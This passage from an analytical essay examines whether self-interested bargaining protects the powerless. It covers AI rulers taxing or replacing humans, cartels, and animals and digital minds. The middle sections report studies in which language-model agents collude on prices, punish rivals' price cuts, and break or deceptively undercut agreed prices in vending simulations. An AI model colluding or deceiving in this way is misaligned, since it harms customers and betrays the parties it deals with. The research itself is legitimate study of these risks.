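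But patience protects people only if taxing them is the best use of what they have. Suppose the AI could replace the miners with machines that produce 200 tonnes a year. The switch would cost it the equivalent of 500 tonnes this year, and the machines would produce nothing until next year. It would prefer this to taxing the miners if its δ were above 0.8, so it would tax them at 0.6 but replace them at 0.9. The patience that Thompson relies on would make the AI more willing to bear a large cost now for later gains.

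Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better at mining zinc, it might have more valuable things to do with its time. But it could want the land and energy that people use, just as Ruth might outbid Ben for his materials. The argument holds only if human output is worth more to the AI than everything people consume or occupy in producing it.

Thompson also considers an AI with only one opportunity to steal. People could refuse to mine more zinc than they need for themselves unless the AI paid them in advance. It cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it will pay if it is patient enough. Suppose a trade is worth 50 to the AI but the zinc arrives later, while ignoring people and doing something else is worth 20 now. The AI will trade if it values a later payoff at least 40% as much as the same payoff now.

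However, in this part of Thompson's model, the AI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, and cannot threaten them. Slave owners could not only take existing goods but also force people to produce more, by punishing those who refused to work. Thompson discusses slavery separately, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased output. He thinks self-interest would protect slaves from "gratuitous cruelty", though it would not protect them from cruelty that made them work harder.

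An AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to rob or enslave them, but it might still harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to pay. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

Competition might also restrain AIs. If several equally powerful AIs each control an area, people can leave one that takes too much, so a patient AI will take less to keep them. The threat of leaving works only if some rival takes less. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc, be more benevolent, or be better at stealing. Benevolence would help, but then the outcome would no longer depend on self-interest alone.

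People also have to be able to leave. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things to go wrong at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape, and it is short-sighted. Disaster may be more likely than this suggests, because an AI strong enough to ignore every government could probably also close its borders. An AI and its rivals could also agree to send back anyone who fled. Each would gain, because it could then take more from the people in its own area.

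## Cooperation among some at the expense of others

When firms agree not to undercut each other, they harm their customers in much the same way that rulers harm their subjects by agreeing to return each other's runaways. Adam Smith argued that butchers and bakers feed the town out of self-interest, but he also warned in *The Wealth of Nations* that when people in the same trade meet, they usually end up plotting to raise prices.

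### What a cartel costs

Suppose Ruth and Ben own the only two bakeries in a town. A loaf costs them $2 to make, and they set prices in whole dollars. At $3 a loaf, the town buys 90 loaves a day, and each extra dollar on the price reduces that by 10. Customers buy from the cheaper bakery, or split evenly if the prices are the same.

If Ruth and Ben compete, the price falls to $3. At any higher price, either could earn more by charging a dollar less than the other, but a cut from $3 to $2 would leave no profit. If they form a *cartel*, which is a group of sellers who agree to limit competition, they earn the most by both charging $7.

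| Per day | Both charge $3 | Both charge $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves sold | 90 | 50 |
| Ruth's profit | $45 | $125 |
| Ben's profit | $45 | $125 |
| Customers' gain | $405 | $125 |
| Total | $495 | $375 |

The customers' gain is the most they would have paid for their bread minus what they did pay. The cartel is a Pareto improvement for Ruth and Ben, who each gain $80 a day, but it reduces their customers' gain by $280. Of that, $200 goes to the bakers, who charge $4 more for each of the 50 loaves they still sell. The other $80 is what customers used to gain from buying 40 more loaves at $3. The bakers also give up $40 of profit on those loaves, so the town is $120 a day worse off.

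Because the customers lose more than the bakers gain, they could pay the bakers to stop. The 50 customers who still buy bread could offer $3.50 each to bring the price back to $3. Ruth and Ben would receive $175 for giving up $160, and each payer would save 50 cents. But the payers would in effect pay $6.50 for a loaf that would have cost $3 without the bakers' agreement. Each would also prefer to let the others pay.

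### Patience and monitoring help cartels too

Ruth and Ben are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as they were when they traded shoes for hats. Suppose they set their prices once a week. If Ben cuts his price to $6 while Ruth stays at $7, he sells 60 loaves a day and earns $240 instead of $125. If Ruth would respond by going back to $3 for good, then by the earlier formula Ben will keep to the cartel if his δ is at least (240−125)/(240−45), or about 0.59.

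A cartel is also harder to keep when its members are slow to detect cheating. If Ruth blames her first bad week on the weather and reacts a week late, Ben can cheat for two weeks, and the threshold rises to 0.77. Adding sellers makes a cartel harder to keep too, because each gets a smaller share of its profits but could still take the whole market by cheating. The threshold is 0.86 with five bakeries and 0.93 with ten.

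So premise 2 of the bargaining argument may be true and still bad for customers. In Proto and colleagues' experiments, more intelligent students cooperated more, but they had no customers to overcharge. Han, Huffman and Liu, cited in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), studied managers, who do have customers. Managers with stronger cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high. Those with weaker skills overestimated how much they would earn by undercutting, set lower prices and got into more price wars. They earned less, and their customers presumably paid less.

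### Who finds it easiest to organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Each member of a small group gets a large share of whatever the group achieves, and the others notice if someone doesn't contribute. Suppose a legal fight over the bread cartel would cost either side $1,000. Ruth would recover that from 13 days of extra profit, so she might pay it all herself. Together, the customers would recover it in four days. But a customer who buys one loaf a day loses at most $4 a day to the cartel, so one who paid alone would need at least 250 days to recover the $1,000.

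Large groups do sometimes organise, but Olson thought they usually needed either coercion or some benefit that only members could get. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he concluded that no country would ever have all its groups equally well organised and able to bargain their way to an efficient outcome. He expected stable societies to accumulate cartels and lobbies as they aged. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a civilisation that lasts long enough to become well coordinated, but on Olson's view much of that coordination would be between small groups seeking a larger share for themselves. He thought an organisation covering most of a society would behave better, because its members would bear most of the cost of any waste it caused.

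A good reply is that customers could organise too if coordination became easy for everyone. They would benefit most from the change, because Ruth and Ben could always talk over the garden fence, while 90 customers would need meetings, lists and someone to collect the money. Software agents could do all of that for them.

The customers could also break the cartel without paying the bakers, by forming a buyers' club that offers a whole year's orders to whichever baker charges less. If Ruth and Ben each value next week's profit at 98% of this week's, they would easily keep to a cartel with weekly prices. But they would value profit a year away at only 0.98⁵², or about 0.35, of today's. That is well below the 0.59 threshold, so each would undercut the other to win the contract. If only members get the club's price, people also have a reason to join, unlike the household that stayed away from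 the meeting about the well.

But buyers' clubs work only for people who can withhold orders, so they cannot help third parties who could never organise. If sellers get the better tools first, they could also use their profits to lobby against the clubs.

### Pricing software before language models

Sellers may be able to keep prices high without talking to each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms that set prices by *Q-learning*. A Q-learning program estimates how profitable each price is in each situation, updates those estimates after every round, and sometimes tries a different price at random. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually went back to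 cooperating. Results were similar when the number of firms changed or when the firms had different costs.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the two-firm version. Their programs' profits were 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much, and the first lost money. However, such programs need a very long time to learn, and competitors can easily exploit them, so many economists doubted that firms would use them.

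There is some evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they looked for stations whose pricing had suddenly changed. Adopters might have differed from other stations in other ways, so the researchers used the decisions of each brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

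Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In a 2020 working version, Assad reported that in markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. If margins had risen only because the software judged demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The results therefore suggest that the software weakened competition, although they do not show whether the programs were punishing price cuts.

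### Language models as price-setters

Language models don't need the long training that Q-learning does. Fish and colleagues gave pairs of GPT-4 models the same pricing problem Calvano and colleagues used. Each model received past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. For a product that cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47 and the cartel price was 1.92.

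They tested two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. One included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and prices averaged 1.69. The other just repeated the goal of maximising profit, and led to higher prices and to profits close to a cartel's. In February 2026 they tried the second prompt with GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model, and prices averaged 1.79.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models kept prices high to avoid price wars. They rewound the simulations and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Its next price was 0.039 higher on average, a little under a tenth of the gap between the competitive and cartel prices, so avoiding price wars seems to be part of the explanation. But telling models to prefer earlier profits to later ones hardly changed prices, although in theory less patient sellers should find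 it harder to collude.

A firm that wants only profit may also accidentally make collusion more likely. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that tuning prompts for profit made collusion more stable, even in markets not used in the tuning.

High prices do not prove that the models are enforcing a cartel, though. To test this, Tran and Yu copied a market partway through a run, forced one model in the copy to cut its price, and watched how its rival reacted. Only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, out of nine language-model agents that they had not trained to set prices. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a firm maximizing only its current profit would have matched 37% of it. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the other models seemed to follow crude rules of thumb, since their pricing changed when the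 researchers multiplied the currency unit by ten.

Customers pay too much whether the sellers are colluding or just bad at pricing. The difference matters for the bargaining argument because smarter sellers would stop making pricing mistakes, which could lower prices, but they might be better at keeping a cartel going.

Tran and Yu also found that training can produce collusion that nobody intended. They trained small models against a rival that kept undercutting them, and the models learned to match its cuts. When they paired each trained model with a copy of itself, four of the nine pairs kept prices high and made a 10% price cut unprofitable. The collusion was fragile, because a cut of 5% or less was still profitable.

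### Unequal sellers and broken deals

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well collusion survives when sellers differ or there are more of them. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1 and made some more patient than others by telling them to maximise profit over a longer period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
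| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences between sellers in patience or information protected customers, but a difference in ability hardly did. When one model was larger, it set a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took much longer to settle than two equal models did. A weaker seller can therefore do quite well alongside a stronger one, at their customers' expense.

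The weaker side can even gain more from collusion than one would expect from its size. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 models set their firms' output. The larger firms produced less to keep the price up, while the smallest produced more than it would have under competition and sold it at the high price. Olson predicted something like this in 1965, when he wrote that small members of a group tend to exploit the large ones.

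Models that can talk to each other make deals easily but do not always keep them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 a drink and then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 also finished with the most money, $11,182 on average. The others repeatedly asked the simulated management to punish it, but nobody did. Courts that enforced every agreement, including the minimum price, would have helped the sellers at their customers' expense.

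More capable models do not always collude more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed cartels less than earlier models and also made less money. But in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also by Andon Labs, the newer Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when competing with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. How developers train a model may matter as much as how capable it is.

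### More rivals, new entrants and enforcement

Nobody knows whether this kind of collusion would last in real markets. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices fell almost to the competitive level when there were five sellers, which is encouraging because many markets have far more than five. But the models might have colluded eventually if the experiment had run longer, and more capable models might collude sooner.

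Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, and Tran and Yu all kept the same sellers throughout each run, so their results provide little evidence about new entrants. A newcomer to the town with two bakeries could charge $6 and earn $240 a day until Ruth and Ben responded. Newcomers might join the cartel instead. If it costs $40 a day to keep a shop open, six bakeries could share the $250 and each just cover that cost. Bread would still cost $7, and the cartel would spend almost all of its profit on shops the town does not need.

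Enforcement is also uncertain. Competition law targets agreements between people, and Tran and Yu note that it may not cover programs that arrive at high prices without an agreement. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, but a self-interested seller has no reason to give those instructions unless someone requires it. A competition authority could require it, and would be worth far more to the town than it cost. But Ruth and Ben would each have more reason to lobby for a weak authority than any one customer would have to lobby for a strong one.

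## Beings who cannot bargain

People who pay too much for bread can form a buyers' club, bake at home or vote for a stricter competition authority, but an animal that a producer keeps in miserable conditions to supply a buyer can do none of these things.

| | No deal | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0 | 4 |
| Producer | 0 | 2 |
| Animal | 0 | −50 |
| Total for the two who decide | 0 | 6 |
| Total for all three | 0 | −44 |

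The numbers measure welfare on a single scale, so a loss of 1 is as bad for the animal as for the buyer. If the animal would never have existed without the deal, −50 means its life is much worse than no life. Someone who thinks animals matter less than people can discount the animal's loss, but the deal does more good than harm only if they count that loss at less than 12% (6/50) of its size.

If the buyer and the producer are self-interested, they will make the deal, and better bargaining will lead to more deals like it. Suppose there are ten such pairs, with joint gains from 1 to 10, and each deal harms an animal by 50. A pair makes the deal only if its joint gain exceeds the transaction costs.

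| Transaction cost per deal | Number of deals | Bargainers' net gain | Animals' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 4 | 8 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |

When transaction costs fall, the bargainers gain another 42 and the animals lose another 300. Lower costs would also help people who sell substitutes, so the number of harmful deals need not rise in practice. But the bargaining itself does not favour deals that spare animals.

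The tenant above the café could buy a quiet night because she had money. If the animal had money, it could pay the buyer 5 and the producer 3 to call off the deal, and it would lose 8 instead of 50. Since it has nothing to offer, the deal goes ahead. The result is Pareto efficient even counting the animal, unless the producer can treat it better at no cost. Calling off the deal would leave the buyer and the producer worse off, and nobody can compensate them.

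Coase argued that the law decides who pays but not how people use their land, provided that bargaining costs nothing. An animal cannot bargain, so the law also decides whether it is used. If a court gave the animal a right not to be used and appointed a guardian to enforce it, the buyer and the producer could offer at most 6 for a use that would harm the animal by 50, and the guardian would refuse. If the producer owns the animal, the animal suffers that harm. Self-interested people who can choose the law have no reason to give the animal that right or a guardian.

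Animals do have a little leverage, because a sick or frightened one may produce less. Suppose the producer could cut the animal's loss from 50 to 20 by spending 3 on better conditions. He would do it if the extra output were worth 4, but not if it were worth only 1, even though the animal would gain 30 and he would lose only 2.

### Creatures too weak to be feared

Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), argued that people have rules of justice and property only because those rules are useful. Nobody divides up the air, because there is plenty for everyone, and after a shipwreck nobody thinks it a crime to grab whatever will keep them alive. He then imagined a species living among us that could reason, but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment. He thought that humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain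 us and they could own nothing. Our compassion and kindness would be "the only check, by which they curb our lawless will".

Hume added that this is plainly how people stand towards animals. But his imaginary creatures can reason, so their weakness is what excludes them. *Hume on Resentment* points out that they can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, yet they neither take part in the conventions of justice nor benefit from them. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, connects this controversial passage with the idea that justice requires a rough equality of power. Fearon's model of war gives a similar result, since a state, however clever it is, can demand nothing from a neighbour that would certainly defeat it at no cost to itself.

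Hume also discussed women and Indigenous peoples. In many nations men denied women any property, and were strong enough to keep doing so if they stuck together. He thought women could usually break up this alliance by winning over individual men. He was too hopeful, because English law continued to give husbands control of most of their wives' property for more than a century after he wrote. Europeans, he wrote, imagined themselves as far above Indigenous peoples as people are above animals, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Indigenous peoples were therefore denied even humane treatment, the one protection he thought the weak would have.

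Hume expected justice to spread. Families find that they need common rules, then groups of families do, and then whole societies, as people's views widen and they discover how useful dealing with others can be. This is close to the view that progress comes through bargaining. However, on his account justice spreads only as far as dealings that benefit both sides. It would not reach farm animals, because a farmer can get what he wants from them without their agreement.

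### Morality as a bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to derive morality from rational choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone does worse if each person simply pursues the most for themselves, so he argued that rational people would agree to limit that pursuit, and that morality consists of these limits. Moore, in *Gauthier's contractarian morality*, explains that the theory is attractive because if moral rules serve people's interests, it is easy to see why people should obey them, since following one's own interests needs no explanation.

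Gauthier's bargainers may not bring to a bargain any gains they made by worsening the position of the people they want to deal with. That rules out much of the robbery and extortion that threatened premise 1. But they accept this limit because they hope to cooperate, and they have no such reason to spare a creature whose cooperation they do not need. Gauthier accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality of this kind.

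A defender of the bargaining argument could use his theory to rescue premise 3. If only those who can make deals have moral claims, then the people making the deals are, by definition, the ones whose welfare matters. But then the animal's loss of 50 would be no reason against a deal that gives two people 6. Even Hume, who denied that we owe animals justice, thought we owed them gentle treatment. Anyone who agrees with him that animals' suffering matters has to reject premise 3 or find someone to bargain on the animals' behalf.

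Other contract theories seem to leave animals out too. *Contractualism on animals (1)*, a set of university course notes, considers two of these theories. John Rawls imagined rational agents choosing rules for dealing with each other, at first out of self-interest. T. M. Scanlon asked which rules nobody could reasonably reject if they wanted to reach a free agreement. In both cases, if the parties may not bring in prior moral beliefs about animals, they seem to have no reason to give basic rights to anyone except rational agents.

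One reply is that the agreement is purely hypothetical, so being unable to consent does not exclude anyone from it. Eggers, in *Applied ethics: A challenge to contractarianism*, attributes this view to modern contract theorists such as Gauthier, and thinks the worry that small children and people in comas would have no moral standing rests on a misunderstanding. They would be protected if the imagined parties had reason to protect them. Self-interested parents might want protection for a child who will support them in old age, but a producer who profits from an animal's misery has a reason to oppose protecting it.

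The parties would protect the animal if they did not know who they were going to be. Rawls imagined people choosing rules without knowing their place in society, and one could suppose that they don't know their species either. Someone with an equal chance of being the buyer, the producer or the animal would expect (4 + 2 − 50)/3, or about −15, from the deal, and would vote to ban it. Alternatively, a trustee could bargain for each animal. Both are reasonable ways to work out what would be fair, but real buyers know that they are buyers. A trustee in a real negotiation has only the animal's bargaining power, which is almost none, unless the law gives the trustee a veto. The buyer and the producer would together pay up to 6 to prevent such a law.

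Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contract theory is more inclusive than its critics, and sometimes Gauthier himself, have suggested. In his view it can give many animals enough moral standing to require "decent treatment", even if some beings have more standing than others. The easiest way to reach that conclusion is to let the parties care about animals, so that they could insist on protecting them as a term of the agreement. This may be a good defence of contract theory, but it no longer relies on self-interest alone.

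### Animals, future people and created beings

Animals, future people and the minds that powerful agents might create cannot bargain with those who affect them, but self-interested agents neglect some of them more than others.

Markets give future people some protection. A landowner may plant oaks that she will never see felled, because she can sell the young trees to someone who will sell them on. If the timber will be worth $1,000 in 60 years and investors want a return of 3% a year, the trees are worth about $170 today. So a chain of self-interested owners can look after a forest for people who do not exist yet. But at the same rate, a loss of $1,000 in 300 years counts for only 14 cents today. This protection also covers only things that someone owns and can sell, so it does not cover a stable climate.

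Future people will be able to bargain with each other, but not with the dead, whom they can't pay or punish. Some future people will exist only if earlier people choose to create them. Forethought notes that on many views it is good to create sufficiently happy lives, but that people who don't exist can't complain about not being created.

Created beings might not even resent their treatment, as Hume's creatures could, because their makers may be able to choose their desires. Forethought gives the example of digital minds that never complain, work willingly and even enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad for them. The essay credits much of the past progress against discrimination and cruelty to the efforts of the victims themselves, who argued, protested, went on strike and built movements. A mind designed to be content would do none of this. If it is truly happy, there may be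 nothing to object to. But its makers could also remove the complaints and leave the suffering, which would be cheaper if the suffering did not affect the mind's work.

A created being may have a life worth living but still get far less than it could have had. Suppose a maker can create a mind whose life is worth 1 to the mind, or give up 3 more to make that life worth 40. A self-interested maker chooses the first option. The mind could hardly say the deal made it worse off, since it would not otherwise exist. If we count a life barely worth living as better for the mind than no life, the deal is a Pareto improvement, but its total value is 36 lower than that of the alternative.

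### What happens to the powerless by default

Brauner and Grosse-Holz use "tools" to mean powerless beings that powerful agents create because they are useful. These could be animals raised for meat, insects released to make other planets habitable, sentient robots, or simulated minds made for research or entertainment. If digital minds can be conscious, tools might outnumber powerful agents many times over. The value of the future could then depend mostly on how well the tools' lives go.

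Brauner and Grosse-Holz first suppose that the powerful are mostly indifferent to their tools. Indifferent agents do not try to hurt or help anyone, so they affect their tools only through side effects, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect to be random on average. The tools' default welfare, meaning how well their lives go when nobody is trying to make them better or worse, is therefore crucial.

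For animals, this default may be negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit the researcher Carl Shulman with several reasons why evolution may have made suffering more intense than pleasure:

- Animals escape from pain as fast as they can and prolong pleasure, so painful events are shorter and have to be more intense to teach an equally strong lesson.
- One injury can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much.
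- Pleasure has to fade. An animal that enjoyed its food just as much however full it was might never stop eating. Pain needs less of this protection, because it is harder for an animal to learn to switch it off.

Designed minds would not have gone through this process. But nobody has experience with such minds, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not claim to know what the default for designed minds would be.

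The assumption that side effects are random seems doubtful. A tool's welfare might be a matter of luck if it made no difference to costs. But where space, rest or medical care costs money, indifferent owners looking for the cheapest method will tend to give their tools worse lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own examples of side effects that did more harm than good include slavery and factory farming, in which owners saved money by giving the victims less.

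Their main reason for optimism is that they think owners with only a little concern for digital workers could avoid most suffering and still keep most productivity. Suppose one kind of digital worker produces 100 for its owner and has a welfare of −50, while a kinder design produces 98 and has a welfare of 10. The kinder design gives the owner 2 less and the worker 60 more, so an owner will choose it if they give the worker's welfare more than a thirtieth of the weight of their own, but not if they give it none. They acknowledge that kinder designs might reduce production much more than this, for example if suffering turned out to be important for doing the task well.

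Competition might also squeeze out even this small amount of concern. If two owners reinvest everything and the kinder one's wealth falls 2% further behind every year, after a century he will have only 13% as much as his rival. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss the related worry that more rational agents might be less altruistic. Altruism probably evolved in humans as a shortcut, because our ancestors could not work out which acts of kindness would benefit them. More rational agents could work it out, and then help others only as much as suited them. If so, greater intelligence could remove the kindness that powerless beings depend on, even if it improved deals among the powerful.

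Brauner and Grosse-Holz, following Christiano, argue that selection favours patience and need not favour selfishness. Altruists who care about the distant future will also gather resources and defend themselves, and they can coordinate against those who care only about expanding. But Forethought points out that patient agents need not be altruists. They may care about their own distant future or serve a misguided ideology. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also cite Tomasik, who accepts Christiano's reasoning but notes that humane values have only mild control over the world today. He would be surprised if those values gained much more.

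Growing wealth might help more. Once people have most of what they want for themselves, they may spend the rest on others, so even people who care only a little about others could give a great deal of money. Forethought takes this argument seriously but finds little sign of it so far. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants may also have no limit. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has.

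Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect some agents to create minds purely so that those minds can be happy. Such minds could produce far more welfare from the same resources than tools, which their owners design to do a job. Others might create suffering minds out of sadism or to threaten someone. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that many more people want others to be happy than want them to suffer. In a rough calculation based on what they call wild guesses, they assume that altruists will use 40 times as many resources as sadists. They expect threats to use few resources because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone, but this overlooks how threats can benefit the person who makes them.

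If 5% of people were sadists who wanted to hurt some group and the other 95% objected, a legal ban would probably keep the harm well below what the sadists wanted. But the buyer and producer in the three-party deal aren't sadists. If most people buy animal products, the majority benefits from the harm, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument about laws gives them no reason to vote for a ban.

From these points, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude only that the total welfare of powerless beings "may" be positive. Their wider optimism about the future also depends heavily on altruism. They expect the good futures to be very good because altruists will spend many resources on making them so. They put futures with mostly selfish agents among the "rather bad" ones, which they guess will fall fairly close to zero, on one side or the other. For the bargaining argument, the fairest reading of their essay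 is probably that they do not know whether self-interest alone would produce an outcome better than nothing.

### What perfect bargaining leaves undone

Suppose unconscious machines do all the work, nobody farms animals, and self-interested people make every deal that would benefit them. Their world could be very pleasant, but Christiano would still expect it to lack most of the possible value, because its inhabitants would have no reason to create many happy people or to use resources efficiently to support them.

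For example, ten people might own enough to support 1,000 lives at a welfare of 100 each. If they keep everything for themselves, each reaches 150.

| | Ten people keep everything | 1,000 people share it |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of each | 150 | 100 |
| Total welfare | 1,500 | 100,000 |

The ten achieve 1.5% of the total welfare they could have, but their average welfare is higher than the larger population's. Someone who thinks we should make people happy, but have no reason to create more happy people, would also see no loss in the empty places. So how serious this objection is depends largely on how much a reader values extra lives. The animal's case doesn't depend on that, because the animal exists and suffers.

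Self-interest may also fail to ensure that new people are happy. Christiano imagines a future "population" made up almost entirely of automation that experiences nothing, or of minds that crave survival but feel no joy. Such minds might bargain well for what they crave, but bargaining would not lead them to redesign themselves to enjoy their lives. The worry would disappear if productive minds were always happy, but Christiano finds such a law of nature implausible. If a good life consists of getting what one wants, however, minds that crave survival and get it may already be doing well.

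MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a self-interested world to fall far short of the best. They add that people might create beings with bad lives, such as digital servants, for their own benefit. On some egalitarian views, making well-off people better off could make the world worse by increasing inequality.

Self-interest might be enough if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, only total welfare matters and people come to recognise the most valuable experiences by having them. There would still have to be enough people to have those experiences, but self-interested people could create them if they came to regard copies of themselves as part of themselves. Forethought mentions that someone might want 2,000 identical, blissful copies twice as much as 1,000. Such a person would fill galaxies with happy minds for entirely selfish reasons, and Christiano's objection about population would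 be much weaker. But this depends on an unusual idea of what counts as oneself, which nobody would extend to the animals they eat.

Self-interest might also produce valuable things by accident. Almost any ambitious plan requires knowledge, engineering and complex systems, which some people think are good in themselves. But people produce less of something when they want it only as a means to something else. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare someone who loves owning books with someone who only wants to be well read. The book lover will end up with many more books, including plenty she never opens. Similarly, self-interested people would have reason to learn only what helped them get what they wanted.

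## Factory farming as a test of the argument

People make deals like the one between the buyer and the producer millions of times a day, and an animal bears most of the harm. Over the past seventy years or so, breeders, farmers and food companies have become far better at producing meat and eggs. The effect on the animals is probably the best evidence of what happens to beings who cannot bargain when the people who use them become more skilled and better coordinated.

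### How many animals, and how they live

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). Faunalytics does research for animal advocates and takes its figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The total rose by 1.85% in a year, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the official count leaves out some deaths, such as those of male chicks, which egg producers kill because they will never lay eggs.

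The FAO records fish only by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) combined the tonnage with estimates of each fish's weight at slaughter. They estimated that farmers killed 124 billion fish in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. The number had risen ninefold since 1990 but the tonnage only about sixfold, so the average tonne contained more and smaller fish.

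The term *factory farm* has no agreed definition, but it loosely means a farm that confines large numbers of animals in crowded conditions. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that 99% of American farm animals lived on factory farms in 2022. It uses US government criteria based on how many animals a farm has and whether it confines them for at least 45 days a year, but not on how much space each animal gets.

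The global estimates are less reliable. In *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, Anthis and Anthis (2019) estimate that 74% of farmed land animals are factory-farmed, and over 90% of all farmed animals when fish are included. They warn that the figure for land animals relies heavily on a source with unclear methods. They also count virtually all farmed fish as factory-farmed and estimate that 39 to 216 billion are alive at any time, which gives a combined share of about 88% to 97%. The 74% covers only the animals alive at one moment. A farmer can raise several flocks of chickens in the time it takes to raise one cow, so factory farms probably account for a higher share of the land animals slaughtered.

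Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that life on a factory farm is, on average, probably worse than no life, though they add that people still dispute this for particular kinds of farm. If the animals' lives were worth living, raising more of them would count in favour of these deals.

Hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. Shoppers want cheap meat and eggs, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that people developed factory farming technology to satisfy a taste for meat, not to harm animals. Self-interested buyers would be just as happy with equally cheap chicken from birds that had lived well. The harm grew because the cheapest methods anyone found were bad for the animals.

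### How skill and coordination increased the harm

The modern *broiler*, a chicken raised for meat, goes back to the Chicken of Tomorrow, an American contest launched in 1945. Breeders crossed the winning lines to make the first commercial hybrids, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. To measure how much breeding had changed the birds, researchers at the University of Alberta later raised 180 chicks from each of three strains. One was a commercial strain from 2005, and the other two had gone without commercial selection, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. All the birds got the same modern feed and similar pens, so the differences between the strains came mostly from their genes.

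| | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | 2005 strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at six weeks | 0.6 kg | 1.2 kg | 2.8 kg |
| Feed per kg of growth, to six weeks | 2.9 kg | 1.9 kg | 1.7 kg |
| Feed per kg of breast meat, weeks four to eight | 28 kg | 17 kg | 9 kg |

The 1957 birds spilled some of their feed, so breeding improved efficiency a little less than the table suggests. But feed makes up about two-thirds of the cost of producing a chicken, and customers gained a lot. Between 1960 and 2004, poultry prices in the United States rose half as fast as other prices. Americans ate about 39 kg of chicken each in 2005, up from 9 kg in 1950.

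The birds' muscles came to outgrow their hearts and lungs. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* explains that the muscles can need more oxygen than these organs supply, which can lead to ascites, a buildup of fluid in the belly. The danger is greater where the air is thin. A 2026 review, *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, cautions that fast growth does not inevitably make the circulation fail. Breeding also increased skeletal defects and changed the birds' immune systems. Breeders did not intend any of this. In the early decades they selected for traits that, unlike pain, were easy to measure and worth money, such as weight and feed consumption.

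Heavier birds could have been good for chickens as a whole. At eight weeks, the 2005 birds weighed 4.2 kg and the 1957 birds 0.9 kg, so one modern bird could replace almost five old ones. But farmers used much of the faster growth to slaughter birds younger, at five or six weeks instead of the 10 to 12 weeks usual in the 1950s. People also ate far more chicken because it was cheap. *The Impacts of Colony Cages on the Welfare of Chickens* reports that the number of chickens alive at any time doubled between 1970 and 1990, then tripled to more than 33 billion by 2020.

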